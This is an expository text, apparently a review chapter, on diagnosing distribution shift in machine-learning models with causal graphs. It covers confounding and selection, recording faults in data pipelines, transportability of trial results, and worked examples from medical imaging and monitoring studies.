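All of these graphs contain every relevant variable. Now suppose that an infection, U, causes both fever, X, and a rash, Y, and that nobody records the infection. Fever and rash have no effect on each other. Each occurs with probability 0.9 in infected patients and 0.1 in others. When the share of infected patients falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the recorded data change as follows:

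| | P(U=1) = 0.5 | P(U=1) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1), and also P(Y=1) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.18 | 0.11 |

In the source, 90% of patients with a fever are infected, so the probability that such a patient has a rash is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. In the target, only half of the patients with a fever are infected, so the probability of a rash is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.50. P(X|U) and P(Y|U) are the same in the source and the target.

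An analyst who saw only X and Y would find covariate shift, a change in P(X), and concept shift, a change in P(Y|X). P(Y) and P(X|Y) would change as well, so counting changes wouldn't reveal the direction of the arrow, because there are two for each direction. Invariant causal prediction would reject every candidate set of predictors. Perry and colleagues' method allows hidden confounders that are constant within each environment, but infection, the hidden confounder here, varies from patient to patient.

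Attribution would give a definite but wrong answer. A model that predicts a rash whenever there is a fever is right 82% of the time in both environments, because fever and rash agree in 82% of patients whether or not they are infected. The change in P(U) therefore has no effect on the model's accuracy. But with the graph X → Y, the Shapley shares are −6.2 percentage points for P(Y|X) and +6.2 for P(X), which suggests that two substantial changes cancelled out.

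Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that shifts of this kind are common in real tabular data. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but the average level of a hidden confounder differs between environments. A regression on the pooled data finds that Y falls as X rises, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Adding summaries of each environment to the regression, such as the mean and spread of X, restores the correct direction. Adding a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the confounder, improves predictions further. A white blood cell count might be such a proxy in the infection example.

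### A change in who gets into the dataset

Selection can also change P(X) and P(Y|X) together even when no mechanism in the population has changed. Suppose half of a population has been exposed to a chemical, and a disease develops in 40% of those exposed and 10% of the rest. A registry that used to include everyone now includes all the people with the disease but only half of those without it. Although nobody's risk has changed, the rate of disease in the registry rises from 40% to 57% among exposed people and from 10% to 18% among unexposed people, and the exposed share of the registry rises from 50% to 56%.

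Counting changes also fails in this example. The registry's rule depends only on the disease, so P(exposure | disease) stays the same. The wrong graph, in which disease causes exposure, then has one change, while the correct graph has two. An analyst who trusted the count would choose the wrong graph and report a higher prevalence of disease.

### Telling confounding from selection

If several mechanisms seem to change together, the pattern may show which kind of hidden change is responsible. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) develops this idea into an algorithm called STRUBI. Suppose age affects fever and a skin condition affects rash. If the hidden infection rate changes, P(fever | age) and P(rash | skin condition) change, but the distributions of age and the skin condition don't. If the clinic instead starts to admit only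 patients with severe fever or rash, all four distributions change, because selecting on a variable also selects on its causes.

STRUBI takes data from many contexts (the paper's word for environments) and a graph of the recorded variables. For each variable, it tests which contexts share the same mechanism. It then looks for variables that change in the same contexts, using a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For each group of such variables, it calculates

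coverage = number of variables in the group / number of variables in the group and among their causes, direct or indirect

In the clinic, the infection gives a coverage of 2/4 and selection gives 4/4. STRUBI reports selection if the coverage is at least 0.6 and confounding otherwise.

The theory assumes that mechanisms change independently of one another, and that each differs between two contexts less than half the time. It also assumes there are no feedback loops, and its main theorem covers only one hidden variable at a time.

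In simulations with 3 to 13 variables, STRUBI classified the bias perfectly when the researchers specified which mechanisms had changed in which contexts. When it estimated these changes from data, it performed about as well with a learned graph as with the true one, and it outperformed all five competing methods by a wide margin. Nanavati and colleagues also reversed up to half of the arrows in five-variable graphs and describe the loss of performance as modest.

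These tests were favourable to STRUBI in two ways. The mechanism of each recorded variable changed about a quarter as often as that of a hidden variable, and performance fell when the researchers made the recorded mechanisms change more often. The simulations also did not place confounders on groups of variables that already contained all of their own causes. The original example with only fever and rash has such a group, with coverage of 2/2, so STRUBI would report selection when the cause is confounding.

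Nanavati and colleagues also tested STRUBI on real measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in immune cells. When they removed a protein called PKC from the data, STRUBI correctly detected confounding and found three of the four molecules that PKC directly affects, along with two that it affects indirectly. When they kept only the cells with the highest 20% of PKC values and then removed PKC, STRUBI correctly detected selection and found six of its eight causes. In the unaltered data, STRUBI found three pairs of molecules whose mechanisms changed together. The researchers attribute these pairs to known biological links, but some could be false alarms.

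STRUBI is a promising way to investigate data from many contexts, such as a network of hospitals or a long series of months. It can't help a team that has only a source and a target dataset, because a single comparison can't show which mechanisms tend to change together. The main simulations used twice as many contexts as variables, with 500 cases per context.

### Checking a diagnosis when the graph is uncertain

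Since the data rarely determine the graph, the analyst should repeat the attribution under every graph that experts consider plausible and the data don't rule out. Sometimes the uncertain arrows don't affect the result. If earlier screening is the only change in the lung cancer example, the first two graphs in the table of changes both assign the entire loss to P(weight loss | cancer). The team then needs an expert to confirm only that weight loss doesn't cause cancer, and can leave the arrow between smoking and cancer undecided. If reversing an arrow moves the largest share of the loss to a different variable, the team should report the disagreement instead of choosing one graph.

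When two variables are connected but the direction is unknown, the analyst can often treat them as a single variable, which Zhang and colleagues' method allows. The share for the pair is less specific, but it doesn't depend on which way the arrow between them points.

Another useful check is to count the mechanisms that appear to have changed. If almost all of them have, several processes may have changed at once, but a reversed arrow, a hidden confounder or a new selection rule would produce the same result. Before calculating any shares, the team should ask whether the same rules determined which cases entered each dataset. It should also look for recorded proxies of any suspected confounder and add them to the graph. If P(Y|X) changes a lot but P(Y | X, proxy) hardly changes, the hidden variable is a more likely explanation than a change in how X affects Y.

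## How can a suspected cause be tested?

A team can test a diagnosis by intervening on the suspected cause, because the diagnosis implies how performance should respond. The team can reproduce the suspected change in source data with known outcomes and see whether performance falls as expected, or undo the change in the target and see whether performance recovers. In the hospital study, researchers used the second method when they corrected the count of emergency visits.

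### Real changes and recording faults

A model receives recorded features, X*, which a measuring device or data pipeline has produced from the true features of a case, X. The recording mechanism, P(X*|X), is the distribution of recorded values among cases with given true values. It can change even when the cases themselves do not.

In their 2026 paper on counterfactual testing, Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If users listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. A failed table join can produce the same fall, because the pipeline fills in zeros for users it can't match to their listening events. Those users still listen as much as before, and their risk of leaving hasn't changed.

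Suppose the service has 800 active users, 10% of whom leave, and 200 inactive users, 60% of whom leave. The model flags everyone with no recorded activity. In one scenario, half of the active users stop listening and become as likely to leave as other inactive users. In the other, the join fails for a random half of all users.

| | Source | Users stop listening | Join fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as active | 800 | 400 | 400 |
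| Recorded as inactive (flagged) | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Users who leave | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged users who leave | 120 | 360 | 160 |
| F1 score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged users who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of leavers. In this example, the score rises in one scenario and falls in the other, although the recorded inputs are the same in both.

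No method that sees only the recorded inputs can get both scenarios right. Importance weighting counts each inactive source user three times and each active one half a time, which gives an F1 score of 0.72 in both. This is correct if users have really stopped listening. Optimal transport treats the shift as a change in the records. It pairs source cases with target cases so that the total distance between them is as small as possible:

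minimise Σ π(s,t) · distance(s,t)

π(s,t) is the amount of source case s that the method assigns to target case t, and each case has to be fully assigned. The target case then inherits the outcome of its source partner. In the example, this moves 400 active users to zero activity and keeps their outcomes, so the estimate is about 0.40 in both scenarios.

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) developed this use of optimal transport in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*. They prove that if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the outcome probabilities of matched cases differ by at most ε, the estimated loss is wrong by at most 2ε. The method therefore suits a shift caused by a dirty camera lens, which alters an image but not what it shows, but not one caused by users losing interest in the service.

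Leest and colleagues ran the comparison on real subscription data with a model based on decision trees. To simulate a change in behaviour, they sampled more users with low activity. To simulate a failed join, they set the activity features to zero for a random half of the rows. The average errors in the estimated F1 score were:

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
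|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failure | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when the change was the kind it assumes. When the change was the other kind, the method's estimate was worse than assuming no change. When both kinds of change occurred, assuming no change gave a smaller error than either method.

### Reproducing both changes together

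Since the recorded inputs can't show which mechanism changed, Leest and colleagues use information about how the pipeline produced them. Their method has five steps:

1. Log how the pipeline produced each value, for example whether a join succeeded or which version of the code ran.
2. Compare the logs from the source and the target to find the recording mechanisms that changed.
3. Apply the same faults to the source data.
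4. Weight the source cases to resemble the target population, using only variables that the faults didn't affect.
5. Run the model on the altered source cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

The third step depends on the fault:

| Fault | What the team logs | How it reproduces the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field or failed join | Whether each value or join is missing | Remove values at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does |
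| Outdated snapshot | Age of the snapshot | Substitute values from an equally old snapshot |
| Delayed stream of events | Length of the delay | Cut off each history that much earlier and recalculate the features |
| Changed conversion or code | Raw inputs alongside the resulting values | Learn the new conversion from target data and apply it to the source inputs |

The fourth step is importance weighting on A, the variables unaffected by the faults. This reproduces the whole change in population only if the source and target overlap, as usual, and cases with the same A have the same distribution of other features and outcomes in both settings. For example, if all the activity data are out of date, the team can weight only by age and country. The weights will then capture an influx of young users, but not a decline in listening among users of the same age and country.

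A log of whether the join succeeded for each row helps when the join fails and user behavior changes at the same time. Suppose that half of the active users stop listening and the join also fails for half of all users. Recorded activity is still correct for users whose join succeeded, and 40% of them are active, compared with 80% in the source. If the join failed at random, the team can use these users to calculate the weights. It then applies the weights to all source users and sets activity to zero for half of them. This gives the correct F1 score, 0.63. Importance weighting on all the recorded data would give 0.74, and optimal transport 0.36. Assuming no change would give 0.60, which is close only because the two changes nearly cancel.

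The same approach can estimate how much a repair would help. The team runs the test twice, once with every current fault and once without the fault in question:

gain from repair = performance without this fault − performance with all current faults

Both tests use the target population. In the example, repairing the join would raise the F1 score there from 0.63 to 0.72, a gain of 0.09. If the team tested the repair on the original population, it would expect a gain of 0.20 (from 0.40 to 0.60), more than twice the real gain.

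### How accurate are the estimates?

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark, and on data about music subscriptions, taxi trips and loan defaults. The data already differed between source and target, and the researchers added the recording faults. The table shows some of the average errors in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

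| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Music, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Music, outdated values | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Music, changed conversions | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

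Reproducing both changes usually gave the smallest error, though the last row is an exception. For missing values in the music data, the error was 9.5 points with the population weights alone, 10.2 with the faults alone, and 6.8 with both. Even 6.8 points is a large error for a team deciding whether to switch a model off.

The estimates of repair gains were more accurate. For missing values in the music data, the true gain averaged about 3.3 points and the estimate was off by 1.6. This is probably because the gain is the difference between two tests on the same cases, so errors common to both cancel. Weighting by the target population reduced the error in all 30 combinations of data, fault and performance measure, but the error still grew as the two populations became less alike.

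The researchers also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring for the music service, with five faults and a 37-day wait for outcomes. In week 6, a table join failed for many users, but repairing it would have gained little, and a changed payment code mattered more. In week 9, correcting a change in monetary units was by far the most valuable repair. The full method identified this repair but underestimated the gain. Without the population weights, the repair appeared slightly harmful.

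The method failed in other weeks, underestimating performance in week 4 and missing a sharp decline in week 8, when the proportion of users who left nearly doubled. That decline occurred even without the added faults, and Leest and colleagues didn't establish its cause. Users with the same recorded features may have become more likely to leave, a change that the weights can't reproduce.

These experiments are good evidence that teams should treat real changes and recording faults separately. They are weaker evidence of how the method would work in practice, because the researchers specified which faults had occurred. When they added four faults but left some unspecified, the average error grew with the number left out. They didn't test what happens when a team identifies the wrong fault. Such gaps are common in this field. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan,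 Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related tools, and found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings.

### Drawing the world and the pipeline in one graph

A team can only reproduce faults that it has thought of. The causal system maps that Leest and colleagues proposed in 2025 are a way to list the candidates systematically. A map is a causal graph that covers the outside world, the data pipeline, the model and the business decisions based on its predictions. It contains three kinds of variables:

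- real-world quantities, such as how much a customer uses a service
- data, such as the recorded activity count or the model's prediction
- conditions that affect how a step produces its output, such as whether a table is up to date or which version of the model is running

An arrow from real activity to recorded activity represents the recording mechanism. Arrows can also lead from the system back to the world. For example, a company's decision to contact a customer affects which promotions that customer receives. A new contact policy can therefore change which customers a second model ranks promotions for, which would be a distribution shift caused by the company itself.

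Engineers use the map to decide where to look next in the staged search described earlier. Suppose attribution traces a shift in the promotion rankings to the activity features. If the rate of parsing errors accounts for the shift, engineers have found the fault. If an intermediate table accounts for it but no recorded condition does, they have to manually inspect the step that produces the table. If the shift is already present in the first data to enter the pipeline, they look for causes in the outside world, such as an interruption in service.

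Sometimes none of the known outside causes explains the shift either. Leest and colleagues label this result "cannot determine", because the cause could still be an unlogged fault or something hidden, such as a new product feature that changed how customers behave. That label is more useful than the definite but wrong answer that attribution produced for the unrecorded infection.

The maps extend *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods that use information beyond a model's features, predictions and outcomes. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which held focus groups with 37 practitioners from seven organisations, found that teams already record some of this information, including details of their pipelines and outside factors such as customer segments. But a full map would require tracing individual cases from the raw data to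 the final decision, and current tools mostly track whole tables or columns.

### Altering the data that fail

A team without detailed logs may still be able to alter the failing data and run the system again. *DataExposer* (Galhotra, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) automates this approach. It needs one dataset on which the system works and one on which it fails. It lists the properties that differ, such as the range of a variable, the share of missing values or the correlation between two columns. It then changes the failing data to match the working data, one property at a time. If the system performs better, the tool keeps the change and continues until performance is acceptable. Finally, it drops any unnecessary changes.

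One example is a model that decides which customers get discounts and is biased by race and gender. Its bias score is 0.75, and the company wants it below 0.20. Removing the association between race and spending in the training data lowers the score to 0.35. Then adding more records of women who spend a lot lowers it below 0.20. Neither change is enough alone, so the explanation includes both.

In three case studies with real data, the tool found the cause after one or two reruns, while a method that learned to predict failures from many altered datasets needed between 303 and 5,900. The reruns show only that the system is sensitive to a property of the data, not whether that property came from a recording fault, a change in the population or how the cases were selected. Galhotra and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they describe them as "causally verified root causes".

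Undoing a change can also test an attribution. Decker and colleagues added simulated camera faults to four sets of images, used their method to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the extra loss, and then restored groups of pixels. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, depending on the images and the fault. Pixels can shift and be important to the model's predictions without contributing much to the loss, and a simpler method that selected pixels on those two criteria had correlations between −0.04 and 0.31.

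### The kidney ultrasound trial

Doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto used this kind of test on a real failure. Their model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports how the model performed on new patients. In a silent trial, a model makes predictions for patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions, so a bad model can't affect the patients' care.

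The model's area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, was 0.90 on held-out cases from the original data. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, it was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged all 523 kidneys there as obstructed, although only 136 were.

The team suspected three causes. The patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61 in the original data. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. The original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files.

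The researchers gave the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, then set each to zero in turn to see which mattered more. Finally, they saved the new images as JPEG files before giving them to the model.

| Change | Area under the ROC curve in the first silent trial |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Add age and side | 0.51 |
| Add both, but set age to zero | 0.57 |
| Add both, but set side to zero | 0.54 |
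| Save images as JPEG, without age or side | 0.84 |
| Save images as JPEG, with age and side | 0.85 |

The image format caused most of the drop. Correcting for the shifts in age and side made almost no difference, although they were statistically significant and a monitor that tested each variable for change would have flagged them.

The format may not have been the only problem, though. At the chosen threshold, the original model correctly cleared 69% of unobstructed kidneys in the held-out data. With the JPEG images and no extra inputs, it cleared only 26% in the silent trial. The researchers then retrained the model on the original and trial data and ran a second silent trial. The area under the curve was 0.92 from images alone, and the model cleared 52% of unobstructed kidneys. Since both the training data and the patients changed, this trial doesn't show what caused the further improvement.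 The data also included repeated scans of the same children, which the analysis treated as independent cases.

### When several causes interact

The order of the kidney tests matters because one fault can hide the effect of another, and a team that stopped after its first test could dismiss a real cause. The researchers first corrected for age and side while the images were still in the wrong format. A correction for age can't do much when the model flags every kidney, so the increase from 0.50 to 0.51 doesn't show that age was harmless. The comparison between 0.84 and 0.85 is better evidence because the team had fixed the format by then.

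Testing repairs one at a time can miss both causes when two faults have the same effect. Suppose a pipeline needs two joins to record a user's activity, and both fail for the same users. Repairing only one join leaves the recorded activity at zero, so a team that tested the repairs separately would wrongly conclude that neither join was a cause.

Galhotra and colleagues rule out this situation by assumption. Their basic method assumes that each necessary change improves performance by itself, and improves it further when combined with the others. A faster version tests many changes at once and discards the group if performance doesn't improve. It assumes that a group helps if and only if at least one of its members would help alone. In a study of cardiovascular disease prediction, that assumption was false and the faster version couldn't find the cause. The basic method found it with a single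 change. Presumably other changes in the group had cancelled that change's benefit.

Even when each test measures its effect correctly, the separate effects may not sum to the combined effect. In the example of 1,000 users, the change in behaviour alone raises the F1 score by 0.12, and the failed join alone lowers it by 0.20. Together they raise it by 0.03. The separate effects sum to −0.08, so the remaining 0.11 comes from their interaction. The join does less harm when fewer users are active, because it can wrongly record fewer of them as inactive.

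A recovery in performance doesn't prove that the team has undone the cause, either. In the earlier example where X caused Y, adding 0.5 to every prediction cancelled the extra loss but left the model with the wrong slope. Conversely, repairing a fault can worsen performance. In week 12 of the music simulation, restoring the outdated activity data would have lowered the F1 score. A larger share of the model's flags would have been correct, but it would have missed more of the users who left.

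When causes may interact, the team can reproduce the changes on source data and test every combination without disturbing the live system. Five suspected faults have 32 combinations, which a computer can usually run quickly. In a live system, each combination would need its own group of users or its own period of time, and the population could change in the meantime.

But the combinations include only the causes on the team's list, so when outcomes arrive, the team should compare the measured performance with the estimate that includes every suspected cause. A large gap, like the one in week 8, means that a cause is missing from the list or that the team has reproduced one incorrectly.

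## How does medicine reason about shifts between populations and hospitals?

Doctors faced a version of this problem long before hospitals used predictive models. When a treatment works in a trial, they need to know whether it will work as well for other patients, who may be older or sicker than the participants. According to *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, several past trials by the AIDS Clinical Trials Group underrepresented African-American and Hispanic women, as well as patients over 40, compared with all people living with HIV.

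Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most writing on applying a result elsewhere lists "threats", meaning things that can go wrong, while researchers leave their own assumptions unstated. They look for the assumptions that would justify applying the result. An effect is transportable if researchers can work it out for a new population from an experiment in the original population and observations of the new one.

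### The selection diagram and the transport formula

A selection diagram is a causal graph for two populations, with an extra square node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. All other variables have the same mechanism in both.

Suppose a trial assigns a treatment X at random and records whether each patient recovers, Y. Age, Z, affects both the chance of recovery and how much the treatment helps. The trial and the clinic differ only in their patients' ages, so the diagram has one square, and it points to age. P(Y | do(X)) is the distribution of the outcome when an experimenter sets the treatment, and an asterisk marks the new population. Then

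P\*(Y | do(X)) = Σ P\*(Y | do(X), z) · P\*(z | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | do(X), z) · P\*(z)

where the sums run over age groups z. The first step only splits the patients by age. The second makes two replacements. Treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so P\*(z | do(X)) is simply P\*(z). And because no square points to recovery, patients of the same age respond in the same way in both populations, so the trial's result for each age group can stand in for the clinic's.

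*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) states the general condition for transporting an effect from a trial to a new population. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(X). An effect is transportable if these rules can turn it into an expression in which the squares, which mark differences between the populations in a selection diagram, affect only terms without a do. Researchers can estimate those terms by observing the new population and take the rest from the trial. The theorem doesn't specify which rules to apply in which order, but *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical test that works for any selection diagram, and examples of diagrams that rule out transport.

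Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger patients and by 2 in older ones. In a trial where 80% of patients are young, the average benefit is 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 2 = 8.4 points. In a clinic where 30% are young, it is 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 2 = 4.4 points. The average benefit is almost halved, although the treatment works equally well within each age group in both places.

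Weighting the trial's patients gives the same answer. *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest* bases the weights on each patient's probability of taking part in the study. In the example, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each older one a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. This is importance weighting, and as usual it reduces the effective sample size, which by the standard rule of thumb falls from 1,000 trial patients to about 390.

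Averaging over a variable just because it differs between populations can make the estimate worse. In another diagram in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, age is unrecorded and Z is only a proxy for it. The two populations have the same age distribution but differ in how Z depends on age. For example, Z could be whether a patient uses a hearing aid. Suppose half of the older patients in the trial use one, while every older patient in the new town does, because hearing aids are free there. No younger patient uses one in either place. The share of users is 10% in the trial and 20% in the town. In the trial, the average benefit is 2 points among users and 9.1 among non-users, so averaging over hearing aid use gives 0.2 · 2 + 0.8 · 9.1 = 7.7 points for the town. The correct figure is 8.4, the same as in the trial, because the age distribution is the same.

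In a third diagram, Z depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure (Z), and the stroke risk is 5% for patients who reach a safe pressure and 15% for the rest. If 80% of treated patients reach it in the trial and 50% in the clinic, their risk is 7% in the trial and 10% in the clinic. The 50% has to be measured among the clinic's treated patients, not all its patients, and it is valid only if doctors there don't choose whom to treat in a way related to blood pressure.

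### When the formula fails

If a square points to recovery itself, the formula no longer holds. For example, the clinic's patients might miss more doses, so that even the younger ones gain less than 10 points, and no reweighting of the trial data could reveal this.

The formula also fails if the analyst overlooks something that changes the size of the benefit. The Coronary Artery Surgery Study compared bypass surgery with medical treatment. According to *Generalizing Conditional Average Treatment Effects From Nested Randomized Trials to Trial‐Eligible Individuals*, the effect on mortality depended on whether patients had already had a heart attack and on how well the left ventricle worked. A hospital that adjusted only for age could therefore misestimate the benefit of surgery. Like any reweighting, the formula also can't estimate the benefit for groups the trial excluded, such as patients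 over 75.

Two assumptions rule out these last two problems, and *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* describes them as strong. Conditional exchangeability means that participants resemble other patients once the analyst has accounted for everything that changes the benefit. Positivity means that every relevant kind of patient had some chance of taking part. The scoping review *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations* lists both among the assumptions of studies that applied the method to trials of bypass surgery, blood-pressure treatment and hepatitis C. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* presents principles endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, which include a feasibility assessment where researchers judge whether such conditions are plausible before they estimate anything.

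Sometimes the trial recorded an important variable that is missing from the new population's records. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) developed methods for this situation in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*. In the age example, the clinic's benefit is 2 + 8p points, where p is the proportion of younger patients. If the clinic doesn't know p but is confident that it lies between 20% and 50%, it can still conclude that the benefit is between 3.6 and 6 points.

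The question is simpler for a predictive model because it involves no intervention. The analyst only needs to know whether P(Y|X) is the same in the new population. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) uses the same diagrams to check this. P(Y|X) stays the same if the model's inputs block every path from a square to the outcome. An input blocks a path that runs through it, unless both arrows on the path point into it, in which case including it opens the path.

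In the lung cancer chain, suppose smoking habits differ between two regions. The path from the square to cancer runs through smoking, so a model that uses smoking carries over to the other region, but one that uses only weight loss doesn't. Wider screening, as before, affects only models that use weight loss, because the arrows from the square and from cancer both point to weight loss.

### Five kinds of shift in medical images

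Castro and colleagues use selection diagrams to classify shifts in medical imaging. They add a variable that ordinary machine-learning definitions leave out, the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of it. For causal predictions, such as a hand-drawn outline, the graph is anatomy → image → label. For anticausal ones, such as a disease, it is disease → anatomy → image. Each arrow or starting point can shift:

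| Type of shift | Direction of prediction | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | P(anatomy) | Age, sex, diet, genetics |
| Annotation | Causal | P(label given image) | Annotation policy, experience of annotators |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | P(disease) | Baseline risk, ratio of cases to controls |
| Manifestation | Anticausal | P(anatomy given disease) | How the disease shows in the body |
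| Acquisition | Either | P(image given anatomy) | Scanner, resolution, protocol |

Modelling the hidden anatomy distinguishes a change of patients from a change of scanner. The study of tumour images from five hospitals counted both as a change in P(X). In a causal task, the relation between image and label stays the same when the patients change, so a good model remains valid wherever its training data covered similar patients. A change of scanner, however, may produce images unlike any in the training data, even when the anatomy is familiar.

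Consider the anticausal task of detecting biopsy-confirmed melanoma from photographs of skin lesions. The relevant shifts are those in prevalence, manifestation and acquisition.

The prevalence of a disease is likely to differ between a specialist clinic and a family doctor's practice. The same finding would then mean a different probability of disease in each, as in the two clinics with different rates of lung cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early oesophageal cancer, identifies three steps where a change in prevalence matters most: recalibrating the model, choosing the decision threshold and assessing performance.

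Manifestation would change if patients at one clinic came earlier, when their melanomas were smaller. Acquisition covers the camera, the lighting, and habits that a purely technical inspection might miss. Butler and colleagues discuss the marks that some dermatologists draw next to suspicious lesions before photographing them. In their graph, the lesion's appearance and the clinic's conventions both affect the marks, which become part of the image. Suppose the source clinic marks 80% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions, and 20% of all lesions are melanomas. A marked lesion then has a 67% probability of being melanoma. If the next clinic marks every lesion, that probability is 20%, the same as for any lesion. A model that had learned to rely on marks would fail there, although neither the patients nor the disease had changed.

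Doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious. A dataset of biopsied lesions therefore doesn't represent the harmless-looking moles that a model would have to classify if people used it for screening.

### Selection bias

Castro and colleagues treat selection as a separate problem. In the five shifts above, something outside the data changes how they arise. With selection, the source and target patients come from the same population, but a rule decides which of them enter the source dataset. What the rule does to the data depends on what it looks at:

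| Selection depends on | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither image nor label | A random sample | No shift |
| The image | Choosing visible lesions, discarding noisy scans | Resembles a population or acquisition shift |
| The label | Hospital admission, balancing cases and controls | Resembles a prevalence shift |
| Both | A curated benchmark | A false association between image and label |

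The last kind is the hardest to correct, because the analyst usually needs to know the selection rule or control for more variables. It can also arise less directly. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) describe a model that estimates tumour size from a scan. Both the tumour and the dose of a contrast agent affect the image, and patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset.

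In a simplified version, brightness equals tumour size plus the dose of contrast agent, which is either 0 or 2. A brightness of 5 could come from a tumour of size 5 with no contrast agent or a tumour of size 3 with a dose of 2. If these are equally common among all patients, the best estimate of size is 4. If the dataset included only patients given the higher dose, the model would learn that a brightness of 5 always means a size of 3. It would then underestimate tumour size in patients given no contrast agent, even though tumour size played no part in the selection. If the researchers had instead discarded images for being noisy, the relation between image and size would have stayed the same.

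Entry criteria can narrow a dataset. Teams in a 2017 competition predicted from CT scans who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The scans came from smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. Dockès and colleagues point out that a winning model could therefore mistake signs of another disease for cancer in ordinary patients. An independent test dataset may not reveal the problem, because studies often share the same recruitment biases. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them.

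Dockès and colleagues also warn against the common response of removing the effect of age from the inputs, as a researcher might do to estimate the effect of a treatment. To predict whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked, they trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 others, who were sometimes older or younger on average than the training group. Removing the effect of age made predictions worse in every case, because it also removed useful information. Confounding is a problem when estimating what would happen if a variable changed, but a predictive model can use an association whatever its origin, as long as the association holds in the target.

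### Attributing errors in brain-lesion segmentation

A model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI scans may do worse at a new hospital because the scanner differs or because the experts there draw outlines differently. In a study published in December 2025, Gordaliza and colleagues measured these two shifts, both of which are in Castro and colleagues' scheme.

Their graph has an acquisition mechanism, which produces the image, and an annotation mechanism, P(outline | image, annotator), which produces the outline that the model should match. They divide the drop in performance between the two mechanisms as Zhang and colleagues do, with Shapley values and classifier-based weights, but their classifiers are neural networks. Whole brain scans are harder to compare than short lists of numbers, so the networks process the images at several scales. They also penalise the networks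 when small changes in the input change the output too much, and average the outputs over altered copies of each image.

The data came from 53 patients at four centres, and seven annotators drew the outlines. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the segmentation model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against each of the other annotators' outlines. In the second, they trained it on data from three centres and tested it on data from the fourth. They measured performance with an F1 score and the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The table shows the average contribution of each mechanism to the change in performance, with standard deviations.

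| Experiment | Mechanism | Dice (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New annotator | Annotation | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| New annotator | Acquisition | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| New centre | Annotation | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |
| New centre | Acquisition | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

In both experiments, the mechanism the researchers had deliberately changed had the larger average share, by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6. Gordaliza and colleagues conclude that a hospital with different annotation rules should standardise its annotations first, and one with a new type of scanner should harmonise its images first. The averages don't show how much results varied between annotators. The loss was minimal for some pairs and reached 52.6% for others.

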